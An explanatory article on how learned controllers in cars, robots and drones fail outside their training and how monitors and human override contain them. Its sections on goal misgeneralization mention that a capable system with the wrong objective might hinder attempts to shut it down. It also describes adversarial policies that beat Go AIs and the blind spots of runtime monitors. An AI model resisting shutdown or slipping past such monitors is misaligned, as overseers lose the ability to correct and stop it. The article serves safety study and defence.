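# Catastrophic failures of learned controllers and how human override can contain them

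## What counts as a catastrophic failure of a learned controller

A learned controller is a program that operates a physical machine and gets at least some of its behaviour from training, on recorded data or by trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. Such programs drive cars, fly drones, move robot arms and regulate industrial plants. They can perform very well in the conditions they were trained for but may fail suddenly in others, and because they command motors and brakes, these failures can kill people. Engineers therefore back up a learned controller with programs that monitor it, simpler controllers that can take over, and people who can override it, which means stopping it, replacing it or restricting what it may do. How much protection a machine needs depends on which failures count as catastrophic, and regulators, engineers and AI researchers have defined these differently.

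### The control loop and its domain

A hypothetical driverless shuttle bus on a hospital campus illustrates how a controller works. Cameras and a laser scanner measure the surroundings, and wheel sensors measure the speed. Twenty times a second, the controller turns the newest measurements into a steering angle and a driving or braking force. Actuators (the steering motor, the drive motor and the brakes) carry out the command, the bus moves, and the sensors measure a slightly different scene. This repeating cycle is called the control loop. At 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, the bus travels 40 centimetres between commands. An error in the loop changes where the bus is at the next measurement, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong and start afresh with the next.

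The controller is a function $\pi$ that maps an observation $o_t$ to a command $u_t = \pi(o_t)$. The machine moves to its next state $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ stands for everything the controller does not command, such as wind, slope and other road users. Training picks a $\pi$ that performs well on the observations and responses that occur in training. Distribution shift is any difference between those conditions and the ones met in use. The observations can change, as when the first snow alters the camera images, or $f$ can change, as when worn tyres lengthen the braking distance. Most distribution shift does no harm. The bus meets a new arrangement of parked cars every morning and drives safely past them, because training on many arrangements produced behaviour that also works on new ones.

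Someone also has to specify the conditions in which the bus is fit to run, such as certain roads, a set speed, daylight and no snow. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Aviation has an older counterpart. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a manufacturer has to consider the full normal operating envelope in the airplane's flight manual, along with the turbulence, lightning and precipitation the airplane can reasonably be expected to meet.

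An operational design domain is a written list of conditions, which may not match the conditions in the training data. For example, the bus's domain includes a freshly tarred strip beside the road on a dry afternoon, but perhaps no training run ever included one. Keeping the bus inside its domain therefore prevents some distribution shift, such as the snow, but not all of it.

### Losing competence or keeping the wrong goal

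Mikulik argued in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019), that the drop in a system's score under new conditions combines two different things, which are better plotted on separate axes. One axis is capabilities, and the other is alignment, meaning whether the system still pursues the objective its designers trained it for. A system whose capabilities fail to carry over simply breaks in new conditions, while one that keeps its capabilities but not its objective will skilfully pursue something nobody asked for. Mikulik notes that for some systems we might prefer total confusion to competence at the wrong objective, a possibility that is missed when robustness is treated as a single scale on which more is always better. The note concerned trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective, but the distinction is useful for controllers generally. Mikulik concedes that there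 is no obvious way to measure either axis.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested the distinction experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally passing the coin by. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. The goal failure was easy to reduce, at least in a game whose designers knew which feature to vary. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result.

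They also measured the difference in a small grid of squares. For each recorded path $\tau$ they computed $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, its average probability under policies that pursue a goal square, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its average probability under policies with no goal. One policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting square moved. Comparing the two values gave a probability of about 7 percent that its path came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 99.99 percent both for a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location and for one that did the task properly, which is why goal misgeneralization also requires a low reward in the new conditions. The method is hard to apply outside toy environments because, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, a sensible prior over goals is hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable.

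When the shuttle bus passes a freshly tarred strip, it steers smoothly off the lane, follows the tar at constant speed and hits a wall. Perhaps the controller lacks the competence to tell fresh tar from the lane. Or perhaps it learned to follow the darkest surface, which in training was always the lane, and it still does so with great skill. Either explanation fits the path the bus took. CoinRun can also be explained in both ways. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent might not recognise the coin in a new position, which sounds like a missing skill.

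Readers of *2-D Robustness* debated in the comments how to tell a capability failure from the pursuit of a wrong goal. One of them gave robots that plan by search as a clear example of capability failure. Their designers write the reward by hand, so the goal is known, but the robots still often do poorly in new surroundings because the search algorithm cannot find a good plan. The same commenter granted that anyone who assumes the robot planned perfectly can infer a different goal from its behaviour. On that assumption, a bus that crashes into a wall was aiming for the wall. If every failure can be interpreted as success at some other goal, behaviour alone can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. That takes more information, for instance from experiments that change the system or its surroundings. Langosco and colleagues ran one such experiment in CoinRun. To find out whether the agents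 were heading for the end wall or just to the right, they made the wall permeable, and the agents kept running through it in all 114 cases in which they reached it.

The most usable rule for the bus comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which counts a failure as one of goals only if the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. If the controller cannot tell tar from lane, and some further tuning would not bring out that ability, then the crash was a capability failure, however smooth the driving. The full term is capability robustness failure, which means a loss of competence under distribution shift.

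### Harm with no broken part

An investigator who takes the wrecked bus apart finds a clean lens, a working computer and a steering motor that carried out every command. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, and no component of the bus fits that definition. The network responded to the tar as it would have on its first day of service, and every self-test would have passed.

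ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international standard ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the specification, for example if nobody wrote down what the bus should do where road works have changed the surface. It can also lie in performance, for example if the specification requires the bus to stay in its lane but the network cannot find the lane. BSI, the British standards body, separates this field from functional safety in the event of system failures, which the ISO 26262 series covers. The standard's predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), now withdrawn, excluded the faults covered by ISO 26262 and included reasonably foreseeable misuse by people.

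AI researchers arrived at a similar idea. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, again without mentioning a broken part.

ISO's categories do not match the distinction between capability and goal failures. A controller that follows the darkest surface and one that cannot see the lane edge would probably both count as performance insufficiencies, since in each case the specification was right and the trained network fell short of it. This is mostly convenient for the people who have to make the bus safe, because they can analyse the hazard before anyone has determined which kind of failure it is.

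### Severity, permanence and the need for intervention

A failure of a learned controller is catastrophic if it leads to death or other severe, irreversible harm unless something outside the controller (another program, a mechanical device or a person) intervenes. Safety engineers have long considered severity and permanence, though their established scales differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, classifies hazards by their worst possible result. (The current revision is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).) The FAA classifies failure conditions by their effect on the airplane and the people in or around it.

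| | Department of Defense | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Top class, "catastrophic" | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million or more | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane |
| Next class down | "Critical": permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | "Hazardous": serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on |
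| Rarest frequency class, short of removing the hazard | "Improbable": below one in a million | "Extremely improbable": on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less |
| Rule for the top class | Risk stays at least "medium" until the hazard is gone | Must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure |

If the shuttle bus ran over and killed a pedestrian, the death would be catastrophic on the military scale but only hazardous on the aviation scale as applied to roads. The military threshold seems better for machines that share space with people on foot, because their fatal accidents will mostly kill one person at a time.

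The two frequencies, which differ numerically by a factor of a thousand, are in different units. The Department of Defense describes likelihood over the life of an item, whereas the FAA gives a probability per flight hour. If the military figure applies to a whole working life, the two agree for a machine that runs 1,000 hours. Over 50,000 hours, the FAA figure adds up to five chances in 100,000, which is fifty times the military figure.

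People often read the aviation figure as a promise of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. It applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA explains where it came from. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems. That left one in ten million for all system failures together. Checking the sum of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

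$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The FAA states that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it in a calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A stricter rule also applies, that no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability. Failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. Adding a second copy of a learned controller's network would therefore help very little under that rule, because both copies have the same blind spots.

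Engineers can measure how fast bearings wear out by testing other bearings, but a network's inability to see fresh tar has no comparable rate, because how often it matters depends on how often the bus meets fresh tar. The Department of Defense says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It instead combines severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. Software falls into the most demanding category, "autonomous", if it controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention to prevent the accident. It falls one category lower if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. The definition of a catastrophic failure needs its "unless" clause because the same network could fall into either category, depending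 on what surrounds it.

Three invented incidents with the bus show which failures count as catastrophic. In the first, the controller classifies a man in a reflective rain cape as glare in low sun, so the bus does not brake and he dies. This failure is catastrophic because the harm is severe and permanent and nothing intervened to prevent it.

The next day, with the same sun and another cape, an attendant on board pulls the emergency brake and the bus stops a metre short. Nobody is hurt. The controller failed just as badly as the day before, and without the attendant the result would have been the same, so this was also a catastrophic failure, though a contained one. A safety record that counts only injuries would leave it out. If the attendant had pulled the brake half a second later, the bus would have been four metres further on and outside its recoverable set, the states from which a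 backup controller can still keep the machine safe, and braking would have been too late.

On the third day, blowing leaves make the controller's commands switch rapidly between driving and braking. The bus stops on an empty service road until a technician fetches it. The controller has lost competence, but the failure is not catastrophic because the only harm is a delay. The same stop on a railway crossing would be catastrophic. Severity depends on the machine and the place as well as the controller, and the FAA accounts for this by assessing each failure condition together with the phase of flight, adverse conditions and outside events.

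A harder case is a bus that runs through an empty pedestrian crossing. No one was harmed and no one intervened, so on the most literal reading nothing catastrophic happened. The Department of Defense classifies hazards by what they "could" result in, and that seems right here too, since crossings are meant for pedestrians.

### Are capability failures benign?

People who worry about advanced AI tend to see capability failures as the lesser problem. Mikulik equates capability failures with what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls benign failures, and goal failures with malign ones. One commenter on *2-D Robustness* argued that capability failures seem much more benign, and that we might also expect them to go away as systems get larger and better trained, while alignment failures get worse.

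Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a capability failure risks only "accidents due to incompetence". Mikulik adds that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one way scale could affect these failures. If a system plans with an internal model of how the world responds to its actions, a better model will probably reduce its incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the part that scores outcomes has a systematic bias, the better model may make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong thing.

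The comparison is misleading for physical machines, though it may well be right about which kind of failure could do more damage in the limit. A user can close the window on a chatbot that produces nonsense, but a bus with an incompetent controller is still several tonnes of metal moving at 8 metres per second, and an airplane without competent control does not stay in the air while somebody works out what is wrong. These machines already have the energy to do harm, and continuous competent control keeps it harmless, so a controller can cause a catastrophe without seeking out a bad state. "Accidents due to incompetence" fairly describes many of the events that severity scales exist to classify, and neither the Department of Defense nor the FAA rates a death as less severe because nobody intended it.

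The claim about scale is also weaker than it sounds. The commenter offered it as an expectation, without measurements. Even if a better controller has a tenth as many catastrophic failures per hour, the total can rise, because an operator who sees that improvement will want more buses. If the fleet then runs twenty times as many hours, the number of catastrophic failures doubles. A fleet of 10,000 buses, each running 3,000 hours a year, would have thirty catastrophic failures a year at a rate of one per million hours. The failures may not be independent, because every bus runs the same network and a single blind spot can cause repeated failures, as with recurring robotaxi faults. Operators also tend to extend a capable controller to new settings. One that handles the campus well is a candidate for the city, where speeds are higher and more situations were missing from its training.

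One part of the argument still applies to machines, and human override depends on it. A controller that has only lost its competence does not counteract a person's attempt to brake. The person must still act in time, and if noticing and reacting take two seconds, the bus travels another 16 metres before the brakes start to slow it.

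## How learned controllers fail outside their training, and why testing misses it

### Confident commands from unfamiliar inputs

The shuttle bus's steering commands were as smooth as usual while it followed the strip of fresh tar into the wall. A trained network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and it will compute a steering angle from any image, whether of tar, snow or static. Training adjusted those numbers until the formula gave good answers on the training inputs. For other inputs, the network extrapolates, which means its answer is whatever the formula happens to give. Extrapolation often works, as it does with the parked cars every morning, but a steering angle of three degrees looks the same whether thousands of similar training images support it or none do.

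Many controllers contain a classifier that outputs a probability with its answer, and both can be misleading. Suppose part of the bus's network computes a score $z$ for "this surface is the lane" and converts it to a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In training the lane was always darker than its surroundings, so the score rises with darkness. The darkest lane in the training data scores 2, which gives a probability of 88 percent. Fresh tar is darker still and scores 6, which gives 99.8 percent. The classifier therefore gives its highest probability to the surface that least resembles its training data. Real scores are more complicated, but the most common networks are piecewise linear, which means that far enough from the training data, the score follows a straight line and the probability usually approaches 0 or 1.

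Unfamiliar inputs can also make a classifier's output unstable. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software switched between several labels for her.

### How small errors compound

A controller's mistakes also change its next inputs. This matters most in imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy the recorded actions of an expert, such as a human driver. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the road from there. Once the bus is half a metre off centre, its cameras show a view that is rare in the recordings. The controller is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take the bus even further off centre.

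Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of controller $\pi$ and $J(\pi^*)$ for that of the expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the average rate at which the controller picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound is

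$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

A short argument is enough to derive it. Let the expert and the controller start in the same state and meet the same random events. Until they first disagree they remain in identical states, so the error rate measured on the expert's states still applies. If $\epsilon_t$ is that rate at step $t$, the first disagreement falls on step $t$ with a probability of at most $\epsilon_t$. After that we know nothing about how the controller behaves. In the worst case it costs 1 more than the expert at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, counting step $t$ itself. Adding up the possibilities gives

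$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon,$$

where the last step holds because the $\epsilon_t$ average to $\epsilon$.

At an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, which is five seconds of driving for the bus, the controller would lose an average of $T\epsilon = 0.1$ steps if each error affected only the step where it occurred. The quadratic bound allows 10. The loss reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that the controller has a 10 percent chance of going wrong at once and then loses all 100 steps. If errors are equally likely at every step, the average loss is about 5. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction in a sequence depends on the one before, and his formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same numbers. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the linear figure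 to 0.2 but quadruples the quadratic bound to 40.

Mistakes add much less cost if they are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ now measured in the states the controller itself reaches. With the same error rate and length, a $u$ of 3 limits the extra cost to 0.3, while a $u$ of 100 brings the limit back to 10. The value of $u$ depends heavily on the machine and its surroundings. On a wide empty road, a good driver can undo a wrong turn of the wheel within a few steps, but on a canal bank the same turn may be impossible to undo. Human override depends on much the same quantity, since the person who takes over must act as the expert.

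The second version of the bound also suggests a way to train. In the DAgger method of Ross and colleagues, the current controller drives, the expert labels every state the controller reaches with the right action, and the researchers add those labels to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the controller's own mistakes lead to, and the total error grows only linearly with $T$ if mistakes are recoverable. The researchers tested the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no harm, but a bus company can't let a half-trained controller crash on a road. The extra data also come only from the training conditions, so if there was no fresh tar on the route, the bus still learns nothing about tar.

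Steering raises a further difficulty, because a steering angle can take any value in a range. A trained controller will practically never choose exactly the expert's angle, so counted strictly its $\epsilon$ is 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. For discrete actions, like moves on a chess board, earlier theory had limited compounding to a polynomial in the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error in use can be exponentially larger than the error on the training data, even if the machine is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly on its own, and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. For example, an error of one millimetre that grows exponentially, by 5 percent at every step, reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres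 after 200.

The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine stable but would destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations to show which machine the learner has. Both machines are stable without any commands, so sending none would be safe, but it would imitate the expert badly. A learner that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two machines, and small errors on that machine grow exponentially.

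Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built to be hard in this way. Plain imitation drifted further and further off course. Random commands, or none at all, did worse at first but eventually did better than every trained policy in the comparison. This system was a worst case, and most robots will probably behave better. The researchers also proved that errors compound only to a limited extent, even with plain imitation, if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert keeps the machine steady.

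Some robots already use action chunking, which helped in the simulation. The controller computes a short series of commands and carries them all out before it uses a new measurement. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues for changing the form of the commands and the data because, given the impossibility result, changing the learning procedure alone would not avoid the problem. On a road, however, chunking delays the controller's reactions. At twenty commands a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.4 seconds, and the bus travels 3.2 metres before a pedestrian who has just stepped out can affect its commands.

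### Inputs found by an adversary

An opponent who searches for difficult inputs can find far more than arise from chance or the controller's own errors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by playing against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker by trial and error to beat it, using less than 3 percent as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker collapsed on the ground in odd positions instead of blocking, and the runner, which had never trained against such an opponent, fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86 percent of the games. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent, which suggests that seeing the unfamiliar positions made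 it fail. Further training against this blocker protected the runner from it, but repeating the search produced another blocker that won.

Those runners were not especially strong players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether more skill removes the weakness. Their adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, with KataGo set to play better than any human. Amateurs could beat the adversary itself. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

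KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a new adversary against the improved version, and the adversary won 91 percent of the time. They also tried a different type of network and many rounds of training against successive adversaries. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

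The Go results show that a controller can be better than any human on average and still have gross blind spots within the conditions it was designed for, since the rules, the board and the pieces never changed. Repairing the blind spots that people have found may leave others. Nobody is likely to train an opponent against a campus bus, and the weather is not chosen to cause a crash, but a large fleet will come across unusual situations without anyone looking for them.

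### Robotaxis in standing water

Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty robotaxi that reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek. On faster roads, Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation software might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, so the company recalled all 3,791 vehicles that could run on it without a driver.

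The software detected the water but treated the flood as something to slow down for, so this was not a simple case of confident misperception. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so the public record does not show whether a trained network or a hand-written rule determined the response. In ISO's terms, the insufficiency could have been one of specification or of performance. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives the consequence as a loss of control that raises the risk of a crash or injury. The same event could have been fatal with a passenger on board, so it counts as catastrophic when hazards are judged by what they could result in.

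Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict when and where they could run. The filing includes no change to how a car responds once it has reached the water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and on May 11 NHTSA required the company to file an amended report describing that remedy.

Nine days later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Claims Journal adds that it reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flood alerts that Waymo uses to plan its operations. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The two accounts are compatible if the car stopped only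 once it was in the water. Waymo said that it had to recover one car and that the flooding had delayed "a handful" of others, and it suspended the Atlanta service for a week. Using weather alerts to restrict where and when the cars operate protects them only if the alerts are issued before the roads flood.

Besides floods, Waymo's software handled stopped school buses and freeway construction zones badly. CBS News lists recalls over both in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

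### How little a clean record proves

These faults appeared in one of the most heavily used driverless fleets in the world. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites Waymo safety data from 170 million miles without a human driver. A fleet with that much driving can still respond dangerously to water, which raises the question of what a clean record proves.

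Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it gets through $n$ test hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the true rate is high, a clean test would be a lucky accident, and the usual convention is to reject any rate at which the chance of such luck is below 5 percent. The highest rate that remains satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

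After $n$ hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. To show that the shuttle bus has less than one catastrophic failure per million hours, its makers need three million hours without a failure, which would take a hundred buses ten years if each ran 3,000 hours a year. Showing that it meets the aviation figure of one per billion hours would take the same fleet 10,000 years. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, which extends the ten years to nearly sixteen. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the engineers change the software, since the earlier hours tested a different controller.

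The limit is an average over the test conditions, so it is most misleading for failures that occur only in rare conditions. If Waymo's cars had driven all 170 million miles without mishandling a flood, the rule would have limited that failure to about one in 57 million miles. But suppose, for illustration, that only one mile in a million includes deep water on a fast road. The cars would then have encountered such water 170 times, and handling it correctly every time would only show that the failure rate is below about 1.8 percent per encounter. A fleet could have dozens of these encounters in one afternoon if a storm hit a large city.

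More testing of the same kind is a slow way to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind give the example of a self-driving car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that putting the car on the road does more good than harm. The researchers argue for focusing tests on the situations most likely to go wrong.

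### Searching for failures

This idea is hard to apply because somebody has to know which situations those are. A good controller fails too rarely for a program to learn from its failures where it will fail next. Uesato and colleagues therefore used versions of the same controller from earlier in its training, which fail more often. They assumed that these versions fail in situations related to those in which the finished controller will fail, and trained a second network on their records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The search draws many random starting conditions (1,000 or 10,000 in the experiments), runs the finished controller on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the controller fails.

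They tried it on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a catastrophic failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. The first four rows below are medians over five trained controllers, so the savings are not exact ratios of the rows above them.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to the first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
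| Saving in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Saving in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided search | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid figures agree with the $3/n$ rule. At one failure in 110,000 episodes, random testing needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000, so a team that tested for as long as it had trained could have seen no failures and concluded that there were none. Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training took less testing and often worked well, but one humanoid had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed from others.

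A search that concentrates on hard cases finds failures more often than they ordinarily occur, so counting them directly would exaggerate the risk. The estimates in the last two rows of the table correct for this by giving each failure less weight the more the search favoured its starting conditions, which makes them unbiased estimates of the ordinary failure rate. The rows show how many episodes were needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence. Such estimates also help in choosing which version of a controller to use. Among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, random testing found no failures in 36 and so could not rank those 36. The guided method chose a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the newest version was not necessarily the safest.

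Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may misdirect the search if the finished controller fails in ways that its earlier versions did not. It may also give low scores to conditions in which the controller does fail, and the estimated failure rate will then often be too low. They suggest running random tests as well, which at most doubles the amount of testing and keeps the search from doing much worse than random testing alone. Finding no failure still proves only as much as the assumptions behind the search allow.

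The researchers deliberately drew every starting condition from the training distribution, which is a more important limit for a machine that has to work outdoors. The search therefore finds rare failures within the training conditions but cannot show what happens under distribution shift. If the bus's simulator has no fresh tar, the predictor will never select a road with tar, however many episodes the engineers run. They can add tar once somebody has thought of it, but the simulated tar may not look like real tar in the bus's camera images.

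## Detecting a failing controller while it runs

Tests before release cover only the conditions someone thought to include, so the shuttle bus also needs a check that runs while it is on the road. A runtime monitor is a program that computes a score from the data available at each moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which signals that the controller may be failing. The monitor usually cannot compute the right steering angle itself, because a program that could would be a better controller.

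### What monitors measure

The most obvious check is whether the controller's inputs are unfamiliar. One method compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how far it lies from the embeddings of earlier, normal images. Another trains a network to compress and rebuild normal inputs, then uses the rebuilding error to measure unfamiliarity, since the network should rebuild strange inputs badly. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAPT* that this does not always hold, because such networks can rate some unfamiliar inputs as more probable than complicated ones from training. A smooth black strip of tar may well be such an input.

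A monitor can also compare several networks that learned from the same data but started from different random values. Training makes their outputs similar on familiar inputs, but they may differ on others. The monitor does nothing if five networks output steering angles between 2 and 4 degrees, but raises an alarm if the angles range from 15 degrees left to 20 degrees right. Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, and they may all make the same mistake and follow the tar. Munn and colleagues add that this method can miss changes in how a machine responds to commands.

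Motion prediction is better suited to such changes. The monitor predicts the next state from the current state and the command, then compares the prediction with the next measurement. If the bus brakes at 3 metres per second squared from 8 metres per second, its speed should be 5 metres per second one second later. A measured speed of 7 metres per second suggests that the tyres are slipping, even if every camera image looks ordinary. However, the drive along the tar would get a normal score, because the bus responded to its steering as predicted.

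Other monitors check only the controller's commands. A controller that keeps switching between plans to pass a parked van on the left and on the right is probably failing. A monitor can also check whether the machine is making progress with its task, for example by giving a video of the run to a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images.

### A monitor for a humanoid robot

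RAPT checks a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, 50 times a second. Munn and colleagues first ran trained controllers for four tasks in simulation and recorded the robot's normal behaviour as about 140 numbers per time step from its internal sensors. They then trained a network to reproduce these numbers. The network keeps a running summary of recent measurements, so it can detect an unusual sequence of ordinary postures. It also compresses its data through a bottleneck, which discourages it from simply copying the input.

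For each measurement $o_{t,i}$ the network outputs an expected value $\mu_{t,i}$ and a variance $\sigma_{t,i}^2$. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which for a normal distribution is

$$\ell_{t,i} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(o_{t,i}-\mu_{t,i})^2}{\sigma_{t,i}^2} + \ln(2\pi\sigma_{t,i}^2)\right].$$

The first term measures a deviation relative to the usual variation. A joint angle 2 degrees from its expected value adds 8 to the score if the standard deviation is half a degree, but only 0.125 if the standard deviation is 4 degrees.

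A real robot always differs somewhat from the simulated one in friction, sensor noise and delays, so thresholds from simulation would cause constant false alarms. The researchers therefore run the real robot briefly under normal conditions and record the highest scores. After that, RAPT raises an alarm in any of three cases:

- the score of a single measurement exceeds its recorded maximum by more than five standard deviations;
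- the average score over all measurements exceeds its recorded maximum by more than three;
- a measurement leaves its normal range, which the researchers widen by 20 percent at each end on the real robot.

The average alone would miss many faults, because a rise of 70 in one of the 140 scores raises the average by only 0.5. Across 48 versions of the monitor, scoring by the largest single deviation instead of the average mattered more than any other design choice.

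All three checks together take about 1.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between commands. In simulation, with thresholds that allowed a false alarm in 0.5 percent of episodes, RAPT improved the detection rate by 37 percent over the best competing method. Munn and colleagues also made 78 runs on the real robot. In 63 of them there was a problem, such as an unexpected load, an obstacle or a change in the ground. RAPT detected 56 of these, while three older methods detected between 16 and 18. In the 15 normal runs, RAPT raised one false alarm, during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run with 30,000 checks. Fifteen runs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate well. With one false alarm in 15, the true rate could be as high as 28 percent per run at the 95 percent confidence level.

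The trained network may contribute less than these totals suggest. In a subset of 27 runs, 24 of them faulty, the simple range check alone caught 15 faults, the network alone caught 16, and the two together caught 18. The network did find problems that broke no limit, including stumbles, contact with a wall and badly tuned wrist motors. It also scores each measurement separately, which helps to explain a failure afterwards. Given these scores, a language model chose the right cause from 21 categories in 12 of 16 failures, and in 14 when it also had a camera image.

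A monitor has to detect failures quickly, which limits the choice of method. Munn and colleagues could not fairly test one competing monitor on all the runs because safety stops ended many of them before it had enough data. RAPT avoids that wait, but they acknowledge that more cautious thresholds mean later or missed detections. RAPT's calibration also depends on the robot being healthy. If a joint is already loose during the calibration run, its wobble raises the recorded maximum, and the monitor will treat the wobble as normal.

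### Fast and slow monitors together

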